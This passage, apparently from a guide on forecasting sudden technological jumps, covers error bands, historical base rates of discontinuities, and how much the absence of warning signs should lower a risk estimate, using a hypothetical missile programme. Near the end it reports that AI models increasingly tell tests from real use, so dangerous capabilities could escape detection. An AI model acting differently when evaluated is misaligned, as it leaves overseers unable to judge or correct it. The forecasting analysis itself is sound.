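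Lafond and colleagues also used a smaller carry-over, 0.19, which would widen the simple band by only 17%, so the exact correction is unsettled. The larger value is safer for planners because it reproduced the errors in Farmer and Lafond's backtest.

### What the band leaves out

The backtest supports the band as a description of ordinary misses. It offers much less support for the probabilities of extreme ones.

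Large surprises may be more common than a bell curve implies. If the missile's price fell in one year to 40% of what the trend predicted, that would be a surprise of four standard deviations. Such a year should occur about once in 32,000 years under a bell curve, but about once in 320 under a common fat-tailed alternative with the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of fat tails in their forecast errors, and their simulations suggest that such tails matter mostly for forecasts a few years ahead. But their 53 short records contain few independent chances to see a one-in-a-thousand event, so a forecaster should not use the formula to estimate how rare such an event is.

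The slope can also change. Farmer and Lafond's records contain several such breaks, which affected the size of the errors they measured, but the formula treats the drift as constant. Wind power shows how a break can build up unnoticed. Baumgärtner and Farmer split its investment cost into the turbine, whose cost has fallen by about 4% a year, and everything else, such as installation and permits, which has not become cheaper. As turbines become a smaller part of the total, the total falls more slowly, and Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind electricity to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to level off near $35. A forecaster who looked only at the total would have extended the old decline. An acceleration can build up in the same way, and may stay inside the error band for years before anyone can detect it.

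A new technology starts its own curve, so an error band around the old technology's curve gives no information about it. Over 150 years, the price of coal moved within a factor of about three and had no long-term trend, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. In Farmer and Lafond's example, a rival technology costs a third as much as solar and never improves. If solar's price falls 10% a year, it catches up in about eleven years. A buyer who tracked only the rival's price would have no warning, whereas one who tracked the price of the cheapest available electricity would at least see the change when solar took the lead. The metric should therefore cover every technology that could do the job.

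The data also overrepresent technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond dropped thirteen technologies that showed no significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged this from the complete records, so a forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out. Lafond and colleagues also warn of a strong sample bias, because most of their records came from published experience curves. If researchers preferred to publish smooth curves, the bands are too narrow for technologies in general.

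Even with perfect data, the forecaster has to choose a model, and the error band does not include the risk of choosing badly. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, obtained materially different cost projections from equally defensible models that assumed the same rate of learning. The models differed in assumptions such as how far experience with one design or in one region lowers costs for other designs or regions.

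Forecasts of how widely people will adopt a technology have a similar problem. They often use an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) shows that standard ways of fitting these curves tend to put the final level too low, sometimes even when 30% of the curve is already visible. A forecaster who made this error would mistake normal growth for a radical change.

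### Decide which paths need a separate bound

A path lies outside the ordinary forecast if, in any year, it is more than two standard errors from the central forecast:

$$\left|\,y^{*}_{t+\tau} - (y_t + \hat{\mu}\tau)\,\right| > 2 \times \text{standard error}$$

Here $y^{*}_{t+\tau}$ is the value on the path being tested, and the standard error is the corrected one. Only paths that meet this condition need a separate bound. For paths inside the band, planners can use the probabilities the forecast gives. Outside the band, the formula still produces small probabilities, but they depend on the assumptions that are hardest to test. For those paths, the forecaster should ask what physical limits, resources and time would allow.

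In the missile example, two standard errors at five years come to 0.69 units. A price of 150,000 dollars is 0.57 units below the central forecast, so it falls within the band and needs no separate bound, although the uncorrected formula would have put it outside. A price of 100,000 dollars is 0.75 units below the forecast, so it needs a separate bound.

The forecaster has to check every year because the price can leave the band and later be back inside it. Suppose the price falls to 400,000 dollars in the first year and stays there. That is well outside the band in year one, and the neighbour could be buying cheap missiles years before the ministry expected, but by year five the same price is back inside the band. A jump of ten years' progress, which AI Impacts would call substantial, equals 0.5 units here. It would fall outside the band if it came next year, but by year five the band is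 wide enough to include it.

The edge of the band is uncertain. For the energy that solar power will supply in 2050, Wagenvoort gives a 90% interval of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 to 290, with almost the same central estimate. A path that reaches 400 is inside only the first interval. When defensible bands differ like this, the forecaster should treat the path as outside, because the only downside is some extra analysis.

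For missile range, the corrected band ten years ahead runs from about 603 to 637 kilometres. A missile would need a range of 650 kilometres to reach the city, which is above the band, so planners there should rely on the 900-kilometre bound instead.

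## Count how often technologies have jumped before

The missile's range would have to jump beyond its error band to reach the city at 650 kilometres. To estimate how often technologies make jumps that large, the forecaster has to count past cases and work out a base rate, which is how often jumps of a given size have occurred in a defined set of technologies over a defined time. The random-walk formula can't provide this rate because it describes ordinary forecasting errors.

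### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts looked for past technological jumps to learn whether AI was likely to have one. Over at least five years, it collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts (2019), many came from questions on Facebook and Quora. The group also offered a bounty.

For the candidates they pursued, the researchers chose metrics with usable historical data, such as the longest bridge span or the pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. This gave them 38 trends (37 by one count) in 21 areas. They checked every reading in each trend and recorded a jump wherever progress arrived at least ten years early.

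This arithmetic flags many jumps that mean little. One series estimates book production in western Europe only every fifty or hundred years, so it is not surprising that four of its estimates are more than a century ahead of the trend. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) therefore judged case by case which jumps were robust, meaning clear departures from the trend, and required a larger jump where the trend was more ambiguous.

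The survey found 88 jumps of ten years or more, caused by 63 events, since one event can move several metrics. Ten events caused a robust jump of more than a hundred years, and another five caused one of between ten and a hundred years. The other 48 departed from trends too short, sparse or uneven to make the departure remarkable. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one robust jump of more than a hundred years, while 18 had no jump of even ten years. Grace expects that further checking would change many details, but would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

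Five of these ten events show how different the causes can be. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for only about a month and needed 16 hours to send 98 words. It was still a jump of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, though ships remained faster for texts of more than about 1,400 words.

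In 1919 Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump of 351 years. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903 without affecting the transatlantic speed record, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles a crossing required. Once one could, the record reflected years of gradual improvement all at once. The first intercontinental missile produced a similar jump of about 500 years in 1957. Grace suggests that someone who compared the trends for rockets and aircraft could have predicted it.

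Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists took the standard theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 a new ceramic was found to superconduct at more than 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. A forecaster who had used the theoretical limit as an upper bound would have set it too low.

The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper, hyperbolic curve that warship sizes seem to have followed. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The other five jumps include nuclear weapons and the Pyramid of Djoser.

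Some famous inventions are missing. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that made important progress in labelling images, was only a few years ahead of its trend. The clearest effect of the printing press was to speed up the growth of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 jump, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 before it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who allows for a jump should also allow for a steeper trend after it.

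### Correct for the choice of cases

The survey started from technologies that somebody thought had jumped, so the share that did jump is a poor guide to how often technologies jump in general. Measuring people's tallest friends would be a similarly poor way to estimate the height of the population. AI Impacts therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. However, the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period, which would make their count too low.

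Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to remove the bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

Sempere then assumed that about a third of those twelve would survive closer scrutiny. That leaves 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, with a large and robust jump, which is a quarter of the share in the AI Impacts survey. The assumption has a little support from the survey, which had already covered eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three of them.

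The 8% is still a rough figure. It depends on one person's judgement, and Sempere admits that someone interested in jumps may see too many. A technology also has to have mattered to appear in a history, so even this list probably favours abrupt change. The robustness test could also make the figure too low, because Sempere thinks it excludes real jumps that left poor data, such as the fall in book prices after printing. In Sempere's list, 24% of both broad and narrow fields had a big jump, although broad fields might be expected to jump more often because a field like robotics contains many technologies and any of them could jump.

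### Smaller steps are much more common

Much smaller steps appear in the catalogues of two distributors of electronic components. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records from these catalogues to track capabilities such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they found the level that only the best 1% of products reached. They defined the frontier as the highest such level so far, and an advance as a rise in the frontier of more than 0.10 units on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 1.26-fold.

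A study of 29 capabilities, selected by hand, found 63 episodes of advance, meaning unbroken runs of years with an advance in each. Of these, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. The study also examined 73 three-year windows that began with an advance. On average, the first year supplied 79.3% of the window's total gain on the logarithmic scale, compared with a third under steady growth.

Components seem to improve in leaps in these figures partly because of the method. Because the frontier never falls, an uneven series becomes flat stretches separated by jumps. A gap in the records can make several years of progress look like a single jump. If a window has to start with a large gain, its first year will usually account for a large share of the window's total gain.

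The large share of single-year episodes also does not by itself show a special mechanism, because rare advances scattered at random would produce a similar pattern. Across a wider set of 204 capabilities, the data contain 270 advances in 2,449 capability-years, or about 11% a year. If every year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last one year. The observed share is 77.8%, but it comes from a different set of capabilities, so the comparison is loose. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they would have to test smooth-progress and rare-event models before claiming a special mechanism.

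They also tried to predict which years would bring an advance. A simple model used four facts about the frontier's history, such as the time since the last advance. A second model added twenty indicators of the surrounding market, including the number of products and the competition between manufacturers. Each model was scored on how often it ranked a year with an advance above a year without one, where guessing would score 0.5. Adding the twenty indicators lowered the score in 15 of 19 test years, and by 0.042 on average. When the larger model predicted a chance of between 20% and 30%, an advance followed only 10.7% of the time. The data contained no prices or sales, so better indicators may exist. For now, a forecaster cannot assume that a crowded or fast-moving market means an advance is coming.

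A 1.26-fold step is usually far smaller than the jumps in the AI Impacts survey. If a component improves by 10% a year, such a step equals about 2.4 years of progress, while a century of progress would be an almost 14,000-fold rise. At 2% a year, the same step equals nearly twelve years of progress and could count as a substantial jump, but a century of progress would still require a sevenfold rise. The component data therefore show that small jumps are normal, but are not evidence that century-sized jumps are common.

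### Does heavy investment make jumps rarer?

Counting past jumps treats all technologies alike, but the effort put into improving a metric may change the odds of a jump. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues that large jumps are rare in fields where many people work hard to improve the same thing. The company's safety plan relies on this because it involves finding flaws in safety methods by testing them as AI systems gradually improve.

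The argument begins with large research efforts, which split into many subproblems. Sometimes a technology needs all of them solved, so a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If a project has ten equally long stages and one becomes instantaneous, the project takes only 10% less time.

In other cases the subproblems are alternative routes to the same improvement, and overall progress is the sum of many contributions. A lucky year on one route tends to coincide with ordinary years on the others. For $n$ equal contributions, each with standard deviation $s$ and with correlation $\rho$ between any two, the standard deviation of their average is

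$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With 100 independent contributions, the average varies a tenth as much as a single contribution. If the contributions have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, the average varies half as much as a single one, and adding more contributions hardly reduces the variation. Shah and colleagues expect the contributions to be at least partly independent but don't estimate the correlation, and the strength of the argument depends on it.

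They add that researchers take the easiest gains first, which leaves fewer single insights that could produce a leap.

The AI Impacts data fit this reasoning. Sixteen of the trends measured a feature that was not the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size, and 11 of these had a jump of more than a century, robust or not. Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and none had a jump that large. People presumably work harder on the main job. But six is a small number, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. The survey also isn't independent support for DeepMind's position, since Shah and colleagues already cite it as evidence that jumps are rare.

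The objection they find most compelling is that a system may cross a threshold that unlocks many abilities at once, as aircraft did when they became able to cross the Atlantic. They reply that other technologies have thresholds too, yet rarely jump. This is reasonable for an average technology, but less reassuring if somebody can already identify a threshold ahead, as people could with transatlantic flight.

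Shah and colleagues also allow that a large enough change of paradigm could replace the old subproblems with new ones and set a different pace, in which case the outside view from past technologies might not apply. This exception may matter more than the rule when setting a bound. The 1987 superconductor was a ceramic, while researchers had spent decades improving alloys, and nuclear weapons drew on an energy source that no earlier explosive had used.

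Finally, their claim is about progress relative to inputs such as computing power, data and research effort, not progress over time. If a company increased its inputs tenfold in a year, its systems could improve enormously that year without contradicting the claim. They accept that AI systems that can do expert AI research might well cause a jump in calendar time. A planner who wants to bound progress by a given date therefore also needs to estimate the fastest rate at which inputs could grow. The Manhattan Project, for example, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about 23 billion dollars in 2018 money, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

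### Turn the count into a probability

To use a count in planning, the forecaster converts it into a yearly rate, $\lambda$, by dividing the number of jumps by the number of years observed. If jumps arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next $T$ years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

The term $e^{-\lambda T}$ is the chance of no jump. When $\lambda T$ is small, $P$ is close to $\lambda T$, so a rate of 0.1% a year gives about a 1% chance of a jump over ten years.

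The reference class is the set of cases that the forecaster counts. The table shows how far the answer moves with it.

| Reference class | Yearly rate | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps in all survey metrics, with all years pooled | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Robust century-sized jumps, average survey trend | 0.1% | 1% |
| The same jumps, only in trends that had at least one | 0.2% | 2% |
| Big jumps in Sempere's list, only technologies that had one | 1% | 10% |
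| Steps above 1.26-fold in electronic components | 11% | 67% |

The first two rows come from the same survey and differ mainly in averaging method. Suppose one metric has one jump in 100 years and another has none in 9,900 years. The average of their rates is 0.5% a year, but pooling the years gives one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year. Pooling lets a few very long records dominate, and AI Impacts warns that its pooled figure depends heavily on thousands of early years with poor data, so the higher figure is the better guide for a modern technology.

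Sempere's estimate of 1% a year comes from eleven technologies. Their first big jump came, on average, 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. The estimate applies only to technologies that will jump at some point. If 8% of technologies do, one picked at random has about a 0.8% chance of jumping over ten years. That is close to the 1% from the average survey trend, but the agreement is partly luck because the survey's figure is probably too high.

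The estimate changes again if jumps are counted per data point instead of per year. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a survey trend were large, robust jumps. At that rate, a metric that gets one new data point a year would have a 13% chance of such a jump in ten years, compared with 1% from the yearly rate. The data points are mostly records, and in many of the older trends they were decades apart. It isn't obvious which rate to use. If jumps come from attempts to beat a record, there should be more jumps per year in fields where people make many attempts.

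The small number of events adds less uncertainty than the choice of reference class. If luck alone affected the count, ten observed events would be consistent with a true average of about 5 to 18, roughly a factor of two in either direction. Changing the reference class moved the chance of a very large jump from 0.2% to 13%, a factor of 65.

Narrowing the class to the most similar technologies does not solve the problem, because few cases remain. The best chess programs, for example, had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. But if the true chance of a jump were nearly 9% a year, there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 34 years, and the chance of a jump in the next ten years would be almost 60%. The record is therefore compatible with anything from no risk to a considerable one. Sempere adjusted for AI by assuming a 30% chance that it is a technology that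 jumps and, if it is, a 2% chance of a jump each year, which gives about 5% over ten years. Sempere says this adjustment came from forecasting experience and not from a principled method.

The formula's assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Most of the jumps in the survey came after 1800, perhaps because the data are better or progress was faster. Jumps may also come in clusters, as they did in superconductors. A constant rate would then be too high for quiet periods and too low just after a jump.

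The forecaster has to match the size of the missile's jump to the place at risk. On trend, the missile's range will be 620 kilometres in ten years. Reaching the port at 800 kilometres would take another 90 years of progress, so the rate for century-sized jumps is about right and gives a 1% chance. Reaching the city at 650 kilometres would take only 15 extra years of progress, so smaller jumps matter too. The survey contains 14 robust jumps of more than a century and 20 of ten years or more, or 88 of ten years or more if doubtful ones are included. Multiplying the 1% by 20/14 and by 88/14 gives the city a chance of between 1.4% and about 6%.

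All of these figures assume that the missile is typical of the cases in the survey. An engineer should not accept that assumption if they know that the neighbour has just bought a foreign engine factory, or that the missile programme has lost its funding. The forecaster should therefore publish the reference class next to the percentage.

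## Work out what the absence of warning signs tells you

The city's estimate of a 1.4% to 6% chance is based on other technologies and doesn't account for what anyone has seen in the neighbouring state. Suppose the city's government photographs the neighbour's test sites by satellite, and its analysts have found no sign of a longer-range missile. How much this should lower the estimate depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that analysts would have seen a warning sign by now if a jump were coming. The higher this probability, the more the city should lower its estimate.

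### How far silence lowers the chance

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after an observation. Let $p$ be the chance of a jump before anyone looks, $d$ the detection probability, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm, meaning a sign that appears although no jump is coming. If analysts see nothing, the chance of a jump becomes

$$P(\text{jump} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

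The numerator is the chance that a jump is coming and the analysts miss it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that no jump is coming and they see nothing.

This example assumes a prior chance of 5% and no false alarms, so 50 of 1,000 cities in this position face a jump. If the detection probability is 20%, analysts catch 10 of the 50. Of the 990 cities with no warning, 40 face a jump, so the chance falls only to about 4%. If the detection probability is 90%, analysts catch 45. Of the 955 cities with no warning, 5 face a jump, so the chance falls to about 0.5%.

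An official who feels safe because no warning signs have appeared is treating the chance of detecting them as 100%, and one who leaves the earlier risk estimate unchanged is treating it as zero. Either mistake can do harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed.

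False alarms make silence less reassuring. If the neighbour also tests engines for space rockets, analysts might see suspicious activity half the time even when no jump is coming. With a detection probability of 90%, silence then lowers the chance of a jump from 5% to 1% instead of 0.5%. If signs are equally common with and without a jump, silence leaves the chance at 5%.

The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed the slogan about absence of evidence with a similar rule, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. One of his examples is a search for fossils intermediate between two species. If finding one would support the idea that the species share an ancestor, failing to find one must count against that idea, at least slightly. Strevens (2008) reports in *Objective Evidence and Absence* that Sober takes the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is often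 very weak evidence.

Strevens instead thinks the trouble is that researchers can agree that an unsuccessful search counts against the fossil's existence and still disagree about how much, because the chance of finding it depends on how the animal lived, where it died and where the expedition dug. One researcher may conclude that the animal never existed, while another concludes that nobody has dug enough. Missile analysts can estimate their chance of detection somewhat better, since they can count how many of the neighbour's past tests they spotted in advance. Their estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out any test that is still secret.

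### Which jumps, and which years, the silence covers

A missile could gain the range to reach the city in more than one way, and some ways are easier to detect than others. The table divides the 5% between the foreign engine and the lighter casing.

| Route | Chance before looking | Detection probability | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engine, 700 km | 4% | 90% | 0.4% |
| Lighter casing, 850 km | 1% | 10% | 0.9% |
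| Either | 5% | 74% | 1.3% |

The absence of warning signs lowers the city's estimated risk by almost three quarters. It barely lowers the estimate for the port at 800 kilometres, which only the lighter casing threatens. The casing made up a fifth of the city's risk before anyone looked for signs, and now makes up about two thirds. The longer no signs appear, the more of the remaining risk comes from jumps that would give no warning.

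The absence of warning signs is also weaker evidence about jumps further in the future. The neighbour needs two years to get from a first test to deployment, so a missile due in eight years may have left nothing to photograph yet. If the 5% is spread evenly over ten years, only jumps in the next two years, a fifth of the total, would be visible now. Satellites that catch 90% of those have only an 18% chance of detecting a jump due at some point in the decade. Seeing nothing lowers the chance of a jump in the next two years from 1% to 0.1%, but the ten-year chance only from 5% to about 4.1%. The analysts have to keep looking because signs of later jumps may not have appeared yet.

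None of this changes the bound of 900 kilometres. Unless warning signs would certainly be detected, their absence makes a future less likely without refuting it, and under Betz's more inclusive rule a future that hasn't been refuted still counts as possible.

### What a record without jumps shows

An official might also point out that the missile's range has not jumped in 20 years of testing. If every year has the same chance $q$ of a jump, the chance of 20 years without one is $(1-q)^{20}$. This equals 5% when $q$ is about 14%, so a record with no jumps would be surprising if $q$ were any higher. About 14% is therefore the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for $q$. The rule of three approximates this limit as $3/n$ for $n$ years without a jump, which gives 15% here.

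Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends it for samples larger than 30, so the exact formula is better for 20 years of data.

As with the chess programs, a quiet record is compatible with a considerable risk: at 14% a year, the chance of a jump within ten years is 78%. But 14% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate. A programme with only five quiet years has an upper limit of 45% a year simply because its record is short. Drug regulators have the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance uses the rule to label how common a side effect is when it was reported only after a drug went on sale, which can make the effect look more frequent than it is.

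Forecasters can choose a confidence level other than 95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* suggests that doing so may be important for preliminary data. At 50% confidence, the limit for 20 quiet years is 3.4% a year. Forecasters should choose the level before calculating the limit, so that they can't pick the level that gives the most convenient answer.

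The formula also assumes that observers would have noticed every jump. If they would have noticed only half, the 95% limit doubles to 28%. *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglaries, where a lack of reports is stronger evidence when 99% of a population has answered than when 10% has.

Short records are least useful for judging rare events. In the AI Impacts survey, the average trend had very large jumps at a rate of 0.1% a year. At that rate, 98% of 20-year records would contain no such jump, and it would take about 3,000 years without one to bring the upper limit on the yearly rate down to 0.1%. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a liver cancer study, looked for genetic markers missing from healthy tissue. It had 981 candidates that seemed to qualify, but given the number of healthy samples, the data supported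 the absence of only 8 by one criterion and 25 by another.

Laplace's rule gives an estimate instead of a limit. If an event has occurred $s$ times in $n$ years, the chance that it occurs next year is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

After 20 quiet years, the rule gives a 1/22, or 4.5%, chance of a jump in the next year and a 10/31, or 32%, chance of at least one in the next ten. The rule follows from assuming at the start that every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. That is a poor assumption for jumps, because it implies a 50% chance of one in the first year of any technology. A forecaster could instead start from the survey's rate of one in 1,000 and give it the weight of 1,000 years of observation. Twenty quiet years would then only lower the estimate to one in 1,020, because nearly all the information comes from other technologies rather than the missile's own record.

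Both rules assume that the chance of a jump is the same every year, which is often untrue of new technologies. Suppose research effort doubles every two years, and each unit of effort has the same chance of producing a jump. The next two years will then contain as much effort as the previous twenty. If those twenty years passed without a jump, Laplace's rule gives about a 50% chance of one in the next two years when applied to effort, but only 9% when applied to years. Google DeepMind argues that heavy investment smooths progress, so 50% may be far too high, but the absence of a jump so far can't show whether it is.

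A technology may also have almost no chance of a jump until it reaches some threshold. Aircraft, for example, could not break the transatlantic speed record until they could fly across the ocean. The jump came in 1919, after fifteen full calendar years of flight without one, and Laplace's rule would have put the chance for that year at one in 17. Somebody who compared the longest flights to date with the width of the ocean could have made a much better estimate.

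### Why a jump might give no sign

Sometimes a jump gives no warning. A lighter casing may either survive a launch or tear apart, with no partial success, so the first sign is the first launch that works. In other cases, the signs that people watch have no connection with the jump. Twenty market indicators did not help M'Hamdi and Jeong predict advances in electronic components, so a forecaster who saw no change in those indicators would have had no reason to think an advance was less likely.

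The metric may also be unable to register the change. If the neighbour fires only over its own territory, and its test range is 640 kilometres long, no test will show that a missile can fly 850. Tests of AI systems can likewise be too hard or too easy to show differences in capability. Ho and colleagues point out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. On an easy test, two strong models would both get nearly full marks. Bengio and colleagues add that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

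Secrecy lowers the chance of detection most for the most important projects. The neighbour has little reason to hide a gain of 2 kilometres, but strong reason to hide a missile that can reach the city. Analysts who judge their satellites by how often they spot ordinary tests will therefore overestimate their chance of spotting that missile. The United States built the first nuclear weapons in secret, so anyone who followed only published work on explosives would have had no warning in 1945.

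Warning signs can also be missing because nobody has looked for them, or because people have looked in the wrong place. In 2024 the FBI's complaint centre recorded 16.6 billion dollars of losses from cybercrime, while one estimate of worldwide damage is about 500 billion dollars a year. The figures cover different places and different kinds of loss. Even so, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) warns that a danger threshold based only on reported losses would substantially understate the harm. It also finds too little public evidence on biological weapons to set a numerical threshold for AI systems, and planners should not take the lack of a number to mean that the risk is low.

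### How quickly an acceleration in AI would show

People looking for a change of pace still need a way to tell a real one from noise. Ho and colleagues tested a method on invented data, where they knew the right answer. In one example, they generated 600 imaginary AI models over a decade, with capability rising steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast. They invented 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty and gave each model scores on a random quarter of them, with some noise. They discarded scores near zero or full marks because those give little information about capability.

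The detection method used only the scores to estimate each model's capability. It then fitted a line with one bend to the best models and chose the date of the bend. It reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it. The method detected a doubling of the pace about three months after the doubling began.

Noise affected the detection delay more than anything else. Raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster if all models accelerated than if only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and a fourfold speed-up took almost as long to detect as a doubling.

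The researchers then ran the method on data without any acceleration, and it reported one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The quick detection and the frequent false alarms probably have the same cause, since a method that reacts to a few months of data will also react to chance variation over that period. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, not as proof.

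By Bayes' rule, if the prior chance of an acceleration is 5% and false alarms occur at a rate of 38%, such an alarm raises the chance only to about 11%, while silence lowers it to 0.8%. This calculation assumes that the alarm catches 90% of real accelerations, a figure the simulation does not provide. If that figure is right, silence would be more useful than an alarm.

On real benchmark scores, the method found that the growth rate of capability changed in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 points a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just below the threshold of 2 that counts as an acceleration. It is much better to describe this result as just below the threshold than as no acceleration, because the threshold is arbitrary and METR's task-length figures had suggested a similar change in 2024.

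The simulation tests only changes in slope, so it is of little use for judging a one-step jump. After three months at double speed, capability is three months ahead of its old trend, so a planner who learns of the speed-up then has lost little. A two-year jump puts capability two years ahead on the first day. The method might well detect the new level afterwards, but nothing in the earlier scores would have predicted it. The method also depends on a steady supply of models with published scores, which a secret project would not provide.

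### Allow for a mistake in the reasoning

An analyst with great faith in the satellites might claim a detection probability of 99.8%. Silence would then reduce the city's chance from 5% to about 0.01%, which is low enough for most officials to stop worrying. But the 0.01% holds only if the analyst is right about the satellites. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that every calculated risk depends in this way on the argument behind it. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

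$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analyst's argument is flawed, perhaps because the neighbour has learned when the satellites pass overhead. If it is flawed, the absence of warning signs is not evidence, and the risk goes back to 5%. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.06%, six times the stated figure. Most of it comes from the possible flaw. Better cameras that cut the stated risk to 0.001% would lower the overall risk only to about 0.05%, so the government would gain more by checking whether the neighbour knows the satellites' timetable.

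A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the yearly risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

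That collider's safety case also relied on the absence of past disasters. Cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, and the Earth has survived them. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone able to check would find their own planet intact, however dangerous such collisions were, so the Earth's survival could not show that they were safe. By then the collider had been running for five years, and many experts had missed the flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

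Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, errors in the model that applies the theory, and errors of calculation. For the 900-kilometre bound, the theory concerns the energy in rocket fuel, the model describes the largest engine the neighbour could build, and the calculation turns these into a distance. If engineers are 99% sure of each part, given the parts before it, the bound has about a 3% chance of being flawed. The town at 1,000 kilometres therefore still faces a small risk. Experts make such mistakes even when they know that an error would be dangerous. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

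Allowing for mistakes raises a very low risk estimate, such as 0.01%, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake in an ordinary estimate might just as well have made the risk look too high. The correction hardly matters for an estimate such as 5%.

The harder objection is that nobody knows how large the risk is if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge this about the collider. In the missile example, most of the total comes from a guess at this risk. If the guess were 0.5% instead of 5%, the total would be 0.015%. For technological jumps, the base rate is a reasonable guess, because it is what the planner would have believed without the argument.

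A second argument reduces the problem if it would fail for different reasons. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. The black holes should decay quickly. If they didn't decay, they should be unable to shed their electric charge. If they could shed it, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number, but three independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, would all be flawed only one time in a million. Satellite photographs and records of engine sales are partly independent in this sense, but photographs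 from two satellites that pass overhead at the same hour are not.

### Questions to ask before writing "no evidence of"

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Forecasters who see no warning signs need to ask similar questions and a few more.

- How large a jump do you mean, and by what date?
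- What would people have seen by now if it were coming? If nobody can name a sign, put the detection probability at zero.
- Who looked, for how long, and how many earlier cases did they catch?
- Could their instruments have shown a jump of this size?
- Who had a reason to hide it, and the means?
- How often does the same sign appear when no jump follows?
- If your answer to any of these is wrong, what would the chance of a jump be?

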